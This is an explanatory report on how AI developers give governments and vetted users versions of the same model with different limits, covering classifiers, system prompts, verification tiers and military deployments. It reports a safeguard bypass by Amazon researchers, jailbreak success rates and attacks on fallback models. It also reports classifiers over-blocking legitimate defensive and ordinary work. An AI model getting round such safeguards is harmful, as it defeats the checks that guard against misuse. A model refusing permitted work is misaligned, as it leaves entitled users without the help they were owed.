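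Launches also give SpaceX leverage, even over customers that own their satellites. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it may put its own launches ahead of its customers', and it has a commercial reason to do so because Starlink constantly needs replacement satellites. No other Western company launches nearly as often, so a government that owns its whole constellation could still have to wait for SpaceX to replace a failed satellite. SpaceX could put pressure on such a customer by delaying a launch, without switching anything off, and the delay would be even harder to trace to a decision than a speed cap.

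## How can one AI model be given different limits for different users?

SpaceX converted about 2,500 of Ukraine's Starlink terminals to Starshield without launching a satellite. AI developers can similarly give users different limits by changing the system around a model and leaving the model itself alone. They can also retrain the model, but that takes longer to do and to undo. The choice matters to a government buyer because it determines who can change a limit later and how fast.

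### One model under two names

The clearest civilian example is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations that do security or biomedical work must apply to use it.

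Suppose a hospital's security team wants to know whether a software patch protects its patient records, and asks for a program that attacks the old flaw. If the team asks Fable, a classifier will probably block the request and pass it to an older, weaker model. If Anthropic has approved the team for that kind of work, it can ask Mythos, which has the same weights as Fable, and the full model will answer.

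Anthropic has sold models in such pairs since June 2026. In May 2025 it was already letting some users, whom its staff had manually vetted, use models without the classifiers' restrictions.

### Training a model to refuse

A model first learns to predict text. After this stage of training, it will continue almost any document, including a dangerous one. Developers then teach it when to refuse, usually in three steps.

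1. **Examples.** Staff write requests together with the answers they want, or have another model write them. Some of the answers are refusals. Others are helpful replies to requests that only sound alarming, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "poison". The model trains on these until it tends to produce similar answers.

2. **A preference or reward signal.** The model writes several answers to the same request, and people or another AI model compare them. For a question about nerve gas in a railway station, one answer might explain how to make the gas, another might refuse outright, and a third might explain how to clear the station. Graders might prefer the third. From many such comparisons, a separate program learns to give any answer a score. In a common version, the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's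 score minus B's. Equal scores mean 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

3. **An update of the weights.** The training software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the chance of a high-scoring answer, and moves all the weights slightly in the helpful direction. It repeats this over a great many requests.

To make a government version that refuses less, the developer repeats the training steps with different examples or different instructions to the graders, which produces a second set of weights. It can't delete a single rule for one customer, because the file of weights has no line such as "refuse questions about nerve gas".

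If the weights are private, only the developer can give the model extra training. This may take hours or weeks, and testing the new model takes more time. Undoing the change means reinstalling the old weights, which is quick if the developer kept them and runs the model itself, but slower if the new copy is on somebody else's network.

Trained refusals may inconvenience legitimate users less than they seem to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the first such pair, very rarely refused harmless prompts on topics in its usage policy. But users of Fable 5 complained that many of their requests were blocked, which suggests that the classifiers blocked most of them. A government that wants fewer refusals might get much of what it wants by changing the classifiers, without retraining the model.

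### Standing instructions

Before a model reads a user's question, it usually reads a page or more of text that the user didn't write. Developers call this the system prompt. They might use it to tell the model that it is answering a bank's customers and should not discuss other banks. For a government version, they could write that its users are cleared analysts, that questions about weapons are normal, and that the model should never guess the identity of a person in a photograph.

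The application's developer writes these standing instructions, and for a government version that could be the agency. They are the easiest way to adapt a model because a change, or its reversal, takes effect in the next conversation.

These instructions are also easy to fake. The model can't check whether it is running on an intelligence agency's network, and anyone with a developer account could paste in the same sentence about cleared analysts. Developers therefore train models to give instructions only limited weight, so a sentence that gets a model to discuss blast damage frankly may not get it to explain how to build a bomb. The instructions also have no effect on a separate classifier unless its designers let it read them.

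### Classifiers and where to set them

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Fable as smaller AI systems. Such a classifier typically scores each request or answer for how dangerous it looks. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the response. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups for this purpose:

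- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply.
- High-risk dual use, such as breaking into a network to test its defences.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are open to the public.
- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw or reading through security logs.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups and a large part of the third. They also block some of the fourth, because Anthropic deliberately included a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. If a trick gets a request slightly past the classifier, the request is still likely to be one of the harmless ones at the edge. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

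A developer can change a classifier in less than three weeks, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. After negotiations, the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

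Later versions have become less strict. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that were eliminated had been false alarms.

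False alarms also make a model worse at work that has nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results saying that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the safeguards reacted to tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. For the newer pair, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a related test of scientific work. This gap is much smaller, but the tests differ, so the results don't prove that the classifiers improved.

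In most of Anthropic's applications, blocked cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but the weaker model may be easier to attack. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 did so on the fallback model.

A government version could use a classifier with a higher threshold or a different list of topics, one that only flags requests for a security officer to review later, or no classifier at all. Whoever runs the classifier can make or reverse any of these changes, often within minutes, without altering the model's weights.

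### Why an intelligence agency would want other settings

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first pair, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But a classifier that rarely affects the public can constantly obstruct people who work full-time on the topic it screens for. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically passed his routine defensive tasks, such as responding to break-ins, to the weaker model.

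In a hypothetical example, civilian users send 10,000 harmless requests, and a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 100 of them, which most people never notice.

An intelligence agency then uses the same classifier, and its staff also send 10,000 harmless requests. Of these, 3,000 concern weapons or attacks, where the false-alarm rate is 20%, so the classifier blocks 600 of them. It blocks another 70 of the remaining 7,000, at the usual rate of 1%. The total is 670, nearly seven times the civilian figure.

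The blocks also mostly affect the people who need the model for its main purpose. If each request has an independent 20% chance of being wrongly blocked, an analyst who sends ten questions about missiles has only an 11% chance of getting all ten answered (0.8^10). Long automated tasks would be affected most, because one block partway through can ruin the remaining steps.

Removing the classifier would let all 670 requests through. But suppose the agency's traffic also contains 20 harmful requests, from a disloyal employee or someone using a stolen password, and the classifier catches 18 of them. The agency could instead adjust the classifier using its own ordinary requests. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate on weapons questions from 20% to 2% but lowers the number of harmful requests caught to 15.

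| Setting (invented figures) | Harmless requests blocked, of 10,000 | Harmful requests caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian classifier | 670 | 18 |
| Classifier adjusted for the agency | 130 | 15 |
| No classifier | 0 | 0 |

The adjusted classifier blocks 540 fewer harmless requests but misses three more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm those three could cause. The adjustment also makes the alarms more useful. With the civilian settings, a security officer would have to check about 37 false alarms for each real one, and would soon stop checking. The adjusted settings reduce that to about nine.

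Without a classifier, the model's trained refusals might still stop some of the 20, but they are weak against someone who is trying to get round them. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). Few agency staff would try this, so the stolen password is the better reason to worry. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes misuse by people who had stolen business customers' login details, and says this is hard to detect without watching the traffic.

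An agency might do better with a classifier that looks for an analyst's sudden run of questions about a colleague's family, or about projects the analyst doesn't work on. Those would be more suspicious than questions about weapons, which may look exactly the same whether the analyst is loyal or disloyal.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic says high-risk dual use can be legitimate or harmful, depending on who is doing the work and who authorised it. The company planned to keep blocking requests for such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

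Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to vetted security professionals. The scheme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains in detail.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
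| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that apply for the upper two tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. An approved organisation's administrator usually decides which staff get access. A similar programme covers biology.

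Approved users still face some limits. Anthropic warns that the model or the classifiers may block some permitted work by mistake, and it bans certain activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and damage in the physical world.

This last ban keeps the scheme far from a military version. A government's own testing team can apply, but a military cyber unit might have orders to shut down an enemy's power station, which no tier allows. A link to the military also makes approval harder to get. In October 2026 Anthropic said it took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.

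OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Daybreak Trusted Access, with a lower tier called Blue and an upper tier called Red. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone except organisations approved for Red, which get "reduced refusals". In OpenAI's coding application, a user must also turn on a switch that is off by default, so the same person can get the ordinary limits for one request and looser ones for the next. OpenAI also has separate models for security work, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which organisations with Red approval need further approval to use. Governments can also apply to the scheme.

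The default-off switch is a good idea for a government version. An officer drafting a speech doesn't need a model that discusses attack tools, and a loosened setting does the most harm when people forget it is on.

The two companies began with different policies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, while OpenAI was opening its security tools to more verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's new Astra model. A month later Anthropic opened its scheme to individual researchers. Both companies now have a strict public version and several levels of looser access.

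A company can withdraw access faster than it can grant it. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and those for Red Team Access in two weeks, but it may narrow or end anyone's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Losing access is an inconvenience for a business, but it would leave a military unit in the middle of an operation in much the same position as the Ukrainian drone crews in October.

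Identity checks can only distinguish users by information that is on record. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, and Fable stayed unavailable until 1 July. A government agency already knows its employees' nationality and clearance, so it could apply such a rule without shutting down the service.

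### The written policy

Anthropic's usage policy applies in full to everyone in its verification scheme, whatever the classifiers let through. This matters because some limits depend on facts that no software can determine from a request. A tester who asks for help breaking into a hospital's network may have a signed contract with the hospital or may be lying about having one. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak likewise forbid attacks "in excess of granted authorization", and only someone outside the conversation knows what was granted.

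A government version could have its own policy, with fewer or different prohibitions. The developer can rewrite its public policy at any time, but once the terms are in a contract, both sides normally have to agree to a change. A change can take effect the day it is made, but a newly permitted use remains unavailable if a classifier still blocks the request.

Enforcing a prohibition requires records. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Many governments would not allow a company to keep their analysts' questions even for an hour.

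### Where the model runs

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can see the traffic, replace a classifier or close an account without anyone's permission. Selling through another company doesn't necessarily weaken that control. Cursor, for example, makes a coding tool that offers Claude. Its *Cyber Safeguards* tells customers that Anthropic sets the policy for models with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Cursor can't apply its customers' usual privacy settings to requests to those models.

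The choice of cloud can limit which safeguards are possible. Anthropic's verification scheme normally requires human review of automated warnings, which Amazon's Bedrock service did not support in October 2026. Anthropic therefore offered the scheme on Bedrock only to customers already exempt from its data-retention rules. An agency with its own cloud might likewise have permission to use a less restricted model but lack the equipment to supervise it.

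Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business customer's prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated monitoring runs on them there. Anthropic announced the system in September 2026 and planned to introduce it in phases. A similar design might suit a government that wants monitoring but won't send its data to a company. The government would have to decide who receives the warnings, because monitoring does little good if they go only to the person who ordered the misuse.

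The safeguards around a model work on a classified network only if someone installs them there too. If the agency runs the software, it may be able to raise the classifier's threshold or leave the classifier out, even if the developer objects. If it can also copy the weights, it can retrain the model. As a middle option, the agency could host a locked copy that it can use without access to the weights, though this restriction would end if someone broke the lock.

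Isolation also slows repairs. In June 2026, Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user a new classifier from its own offices. On a sealed network, someone has to bring the new classifier in, and the agency has to agree to install it.

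## Which AI models have government versions, and what is different about them?

Since 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each supplied the US government with a government version of an AI model. SpaceX also sells one, Grok for Government, under the Starshield name. For most of these products, the documented differences are in the computers the model runs on and how data is handled. Claude Gov is the clear exception, as Anthropic says it also refuses less.

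A seller can justify a name like "ChatGPT Mil", which suggests a model built for soldiers, by installing the civilian model on approved computers, promising not to train on the customer's data and obtaining a security grade. The model may still answer every question as it did before. Adding knowledge to the model or changing what it refuses does affect its answers, but developers have disclosed much less about these changes.

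### Isolated GPT-4 and ChatGPT Gov

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. A Microsoft executive said that no major language model had run in full isolation before (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft spent 18 months on the work and hosted the model on its Azure Government Top Secret cloud (CDO Magazine, *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet*, 2024).

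Intelligence agencies wanted help with the growing amount of classified material they produce every day, but they worried that a commercial service might leak it or be hacked. They also didn't want a model to learn from one analyst's questions and reveal them to someone else. Isolating the model addresses most of these concerns without requiring any change to its answers, and Microsoft did not advertise any such change.

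OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. An agency runs it in its own Microsoft cloud, either commercial Azure or Azure Government. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) lists the same features that business customers get and the same model that was then on general sale, GPT-4o. The ordinary usage policies apply. OpenAI said that self-hosting would help agencies meet security requirements such as impact level 5, which does not mean the product already had that grade.

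ChatGPT Gov is therefore a government version only in a limited sense, since the agency gains control over security and privacy but its staff get the commercial product. Many officials were already using ChatGPT without that added control. More than 90,000 people in federal, state and local government had sent over 18 million messages through it since the start of 2024, and the Air Force's research laboratory was using the business edition for administrative work.

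### Claude Gov

In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of custom models for US national security customers and said that agencies were already using them on classified work. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic listed several improvements:

- a better grasp of intelligence and defence documents
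- stronger skills in languages and dialects that matter to national security
- better interpretation of cybersecurity data
- fewer refusals, since the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

The last item makes sense because intelligence analysts read classified documents all day as part of their job. If a member of the public pastes a report marked secret into a chatbot, the report has probably leaked, so a cautious model has some reason to decline.

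Anthropic gave a broader description in March 2026, when it sued the government for designating it a supply-chain risk. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". Its examples include requests involving military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. Anthropic's usage policy also has an addendum that lets government users analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the civilian policy would forbid.

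Anthropic had a motive to stress its flexibility in the lawsuit, because it wanted the court to see it as having gone out of its way to help the military. But it had made a narrower version of the same claim in its sales material nine months earlier, before the dispute became public. The claim that Claude Gov refuses less is about as well documented as anything in this field, but how much less is unknown because Anthropic has given no figure in either the lawsuit or the sales material.

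The method is also partly inferred. Anthropic told the court that it had developed a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks, so at least one government model has different weights from the public one. The fine-tuning probably explains some of the drop in refusals, but standing instructions or looser classifiers could explain the rest.

Anthropic says it has not trained or tested Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and that Claude can't currently do such work responsibly. A model that refuses fewer requests could still perform badly on the ones it accepts.

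Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the same tests can produce different scores for different models. If a test counts refusing a question about weapons as a pass, a model that Anthropic built to answer such questions should score lower on it. Anthropic may have accepted the lower score, marked the test differently for government users, or used tests on which refusing less made no difference. The announcement includes no results, so an outsider can't tell which.

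### GenAI.mil, Gemini and ChatGPT Mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI tools. It opened on 9 December 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work, and more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. By May 2026, 1.3 million had used it. The total reached almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

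These totals include anybody who has tried the portal, so they are a poor measure of how much people rely on it. Along with its May figure, the Pentagon reported "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. Even 90 million prompts would be about 70 per person, or roughly three a week. Some staff surely use it constantly, so many others have barely used it.

The portal started with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon's news service calls it a "special version of Gemini" cleared for impact level 5 (Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). "Special" may refer only to security. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* reports that the GenAI.mil versions of Gemini and ChatGPT have additional security functions, and neither article mentions extra military knowledge or fewer refusals.

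ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini in the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also expected to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

ChatGPT Mil took longer than OpenAI expected. The company announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal in February, and in June one of its officials still hoped for a launch in early July. To prepare a model, staff have to find the computing power, keep track of each user's permissions, gather the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and code-breaking agency,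 then looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape. A former defence official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous".

Most of this effort goes into the environment around the model. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI (2026) said that the system runs in an authorised government cloud and that data stays there and is not used to train the company's public or commercial models. In its launch release, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) gives the system's security grade as impact level 5 and promises "a familiar commercial experience". The release describes uses in planning, logistics and paperwork, and does not mention refusals.

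Two statements are consistent with a larger change. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that ChatGPT Mil is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". But the official was explaining why sensitive data needs a separate environment, and a second copy of the same weights would also fit that description. OpenAI wrote in February that its model and platform safeguards support "all lawful uses". This could mean that it retrained the model not to refuse lawful military requests, but it could equally describe the contract or mean that the existing safeguards would not block those uses.

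The second reading is more plausible given the product's intended uses. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want anyone to use the GenAI.mil models for combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for that purpose. Officials suggested using the models for tasks such as planning for disasters with civilian agencies, reconciling supply records and filling in travel forms. The ordinary ChatGPT rarely refuses such tasks, so OpenAI had little reason to build a model that refuses less.

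### Classified networks and the May 2026 agreements

Combat planning and intelligence work need a higher grade than GenAI.mil has. In its complaint, Anthropic cited reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026. The isolated GPT-4 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Microsoft had built it for intelligence agencies and it was far behind the frontier by then. Once the Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic, it needed replacements quickly.

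On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on networks at impact levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use".

Oracle joined the list later on the day of the announcement. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. Officials did not say which models would run on the networks, when they would be available or what the Pentagon would pay, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks*.

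The eight companies don't necessarily each have a government model. Amazon and Oracle are on the list at least partly because they run clouds, and a cloud company can supply another developer's model, as Microsoft had already done with its isolated GPT-4. NVIDIA is best known for its chips. The agreements show that the Pentagon had approved several suppliers for classified work, but not that any of them had altered a model for it.

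Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was ready to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's products by that month, and that the first "military-tuned" frontier models had been deployed. The phrase "military-tuned" is the best hint so far that Claude Gov may no longer be the only model with changed behaviour, but it is only a hint, because "tuned" can mean anything from retraining a model's weights to writing it a page of instructions.

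Replacing Claude elsewhere in the military was messier. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software and control systems by 1 September, but a month later it said they didn't have to remove anything yet. Antipov (2026) reports this in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, citing the New York Times, and also reports the military's claim that other models had almost entirely replaced its government version of Claude.

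### Does the NSA use Claude Mythos?

In April 2026, two unnamed sources said that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and one of them said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, one would expect the ban on Anthropic to cover it.

Later reports support the basic claim. In June a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had together used Mythos to test highly secure government systems, and that the model found weaknesses within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours and citing the head of the NSA. The official was more careful, saying that Mythos had not necessarily exploited the weaknesses in that time, which is harder than finding them. The NSA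 and Anthropic both declined to comment, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026).

The evidence for attacks on other countries is weaker. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help. The August report that Antipov relays says only that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally, both to test American military networks and to look for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Looking for weak points may or may not be preparation for an attack.

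So the NSA almost certainly used Mythos in 2026 despite the ban, and probably for more than defence. Its access was not secure, and parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). All these accounts predate 25 September, when an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

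It is harder to say whether this counts as a government version. Approved companies can also use Mythos, with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and none of the reports establishes that the NSA's copy differs from theirs. The engineers inside the agency may have adapted the model, or they may have just taught people to use it. The written rules are more likely to differ. Anthropic's civilian policy bans exploiting software flaws, but the company told the court that Claude's defence uses include software projects for offensive cyber operations. The NSA searches Russian networks for flaws, so it would presumably want terms that allow it to exploit them.

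### What developers have published about testing

Developers usually release a major public model with a system card, a long document describing how they tested it and what they found. The launch announcements for ChatGPT Gov, Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil contain no comparable results. Anthropic at least makes a claim about safety testing. Officials described months of security tests for ChatGPT Mil but did not give the results.

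If a government version is the public model running on different computers, most of the public system card still applies to it. This probably holds for ChatGPT Gov. It doesn't hold for Claude Gov, the version that differs most from its civilian counterpart, because fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour that the card measures.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the intelligence questions a model answers badly would help an enemy. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first leading developer to work with the US Department of Energy on testing a model in a top secret environment, and the results of such tests may have to stay classified. There seems to be less reason to hide how often a government version refuses harmless questions, or even which public model it is based on.

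Contracts could fill in some of the gaps, but they are hard to get. The news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The four companies signed similar agreements in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Under its agreement, Anthropic was to identify uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype service for the Pentagon alone.

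### Other countries and open-weight models

Britain's arrangement with Anthropic is much looser than America's. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain therefore has access to a restricted American model but doesn't have its own version. The US government can take such access away, since its export controls of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5.

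A state that wants to avoid this can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own documents and run it on a sealed network. In 2024, researchers from institutes under China's Academy of Military Science and their colleagues described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built from an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce them on a copy in Beijing. The researchers did not say whether the Chinese military had put ChatBIT into service.

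Open weights also let a contractor adapt a model. Later in 2024 the American company Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version of Llama it had fine-tuned on military doctrine and the laws of war, this time with Meta's permission. DW describes Reflection, one of the companies in the May 2026 agreements, as a start-up that makes powerful open-source AI. If the Pentagon receives Reflection's weights, its staff could in principle change what the model refuses.

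For the main American products, the public record can be set out briefly.

| Product | Host | Security grade | Disclosed change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated GPT-4 (May 2024) | Azure Government Top Secret cloud | Top secret | None advertised |
| ChatGPT Gov (January 2025) | The agency's own Azure cloud | Depends on the agency's set-up | None; ordinary usage policies apply |
| Claude Gov (June 2025) | Classified government networks | Top secret, according to an unnamed source | Refuses less; knows more about defence and intelligence |
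| Gemini for Government (December 2025) | GenAI.mil | Impact level 5 | None in the Pentagon's account |
| ChatGPT Mil (August 2026) | Government cloud, through GenAI.mil | Impact level 5 | None in the launch release |

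## How does SpaceX sell Grok to the military under the Starshield name?

The Pentagon added Grok for Government to its GenAI.mil portal on 31 August 2026 and introduced it as a product of "Starshield AI". SpaceX therefore sells the US military both satellite links and an AI model under the Starshield name. SpaceX tells buyers that its satellite service adds encryption and special terminals, but little is public about how the military's Grok differs from the public version. No one has shown that the two products are as similar as their shared name suggests.

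### How Grok came to SpaceX

Grok began as the chatbot of xAI, an AI company that Musk founded in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, where Grok replies to users' posts. SpaceX then bought xAI, effective 2 February 2026. Musk controlled both companies in each deal, and SpaceX describes the deals in its prospectus as transactions "between entities under common control". The merged company was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American, which noted that the merger could help Musk's plan to run AI in orbiting data centres.

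SpaceX has since retired the xAI name and now calls the business SpaceXAI, according to *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*. In June 2026, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink business took over the team of hundreds of experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

The Department of War used the name "Starshield AI" throughout its launch release without explaining whether it meant a company, a division or a label. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had signed a contract with Starshield AI more than a year earlier. That contract was actually with xAI, and Starshield belonged to a separate company at the time. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) names the contractor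 as SpaceXAI.

The simplest explanation is that Starshield AI is a brand for SpaceXAI's sales to governments. SpaceX could also have created a unit or subsidiary with that name and moved the contract to it. Neither the Pentagon's release nor the merger account in SpaceX's prospectus settles the question. If Starshield AI is only a brand, it can't sign a contract or be sued, so another entity must be responsible for the product.

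### From contract to launch

In July 2025, xAI and three other developers won Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each. They were to develop ways of using AI in national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That September, xAI agreed to sell Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*).

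xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), published that December, announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. It also promised a separate "family of government-optimized foundation models" for classified work. When Hegseth announced in January that the Pentagon was adding Grok, he criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he was aiming at Anthropic. SpaceX was one of the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May.

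The version of Grok on GenAI.mil is rated impact level 5, the same as Gemini and ChatGPT Mil. Staff can choose between faster and more careful reasoning and save instructions as "playbooks" for colleagues to reuse. The Pentagon's example uses are supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff.

The Pentagon gave no price for this version. The $200 million is a ceiling on the 2025 contract, and the 42-cent offer was for federal agencies in general, so neither is a reliable guide to what the Pentagon pays for Grok on GenAI.mil. If the 42-cent price applies, Grok is practically free. By contrast, in its dispute with the Pentagon over satellite pricing, SpaceX wanted about five times as much for a Starshield connection as for a Starlink one. Competition probably explains much of the difference, because GenAI.mil users can choose Gemini or ChatGPT instead of Grok, while the military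 has no comparable substitute for Starlink's satellites.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US military used Grok in a war before it offered Grok to its office staff. The evidence is a June 2026 sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He wrote that the department relied on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, which he called the Grok Gov Model, and that this model was running inside the Maven Smart System.

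Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone video, which analysts were then watching for up to sixteen hours a day. The software flagged objects of interest for a person to check. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Maven now displays information from many sources on a digital map and that every US regional command uses it. Maven uses general-purpose models, the first of which was Claude, as well as object-recognition software.

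News accounts disagree about whether Stanley credited Maven or Grok with the strikes on Iran. The Debrief (2026), which quotes the relevant sentence in full, reports him saying that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. MSS is the Maven Smart System, and "frontier workflows" presumably means its tasks that use advanced AI models. He then called this a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

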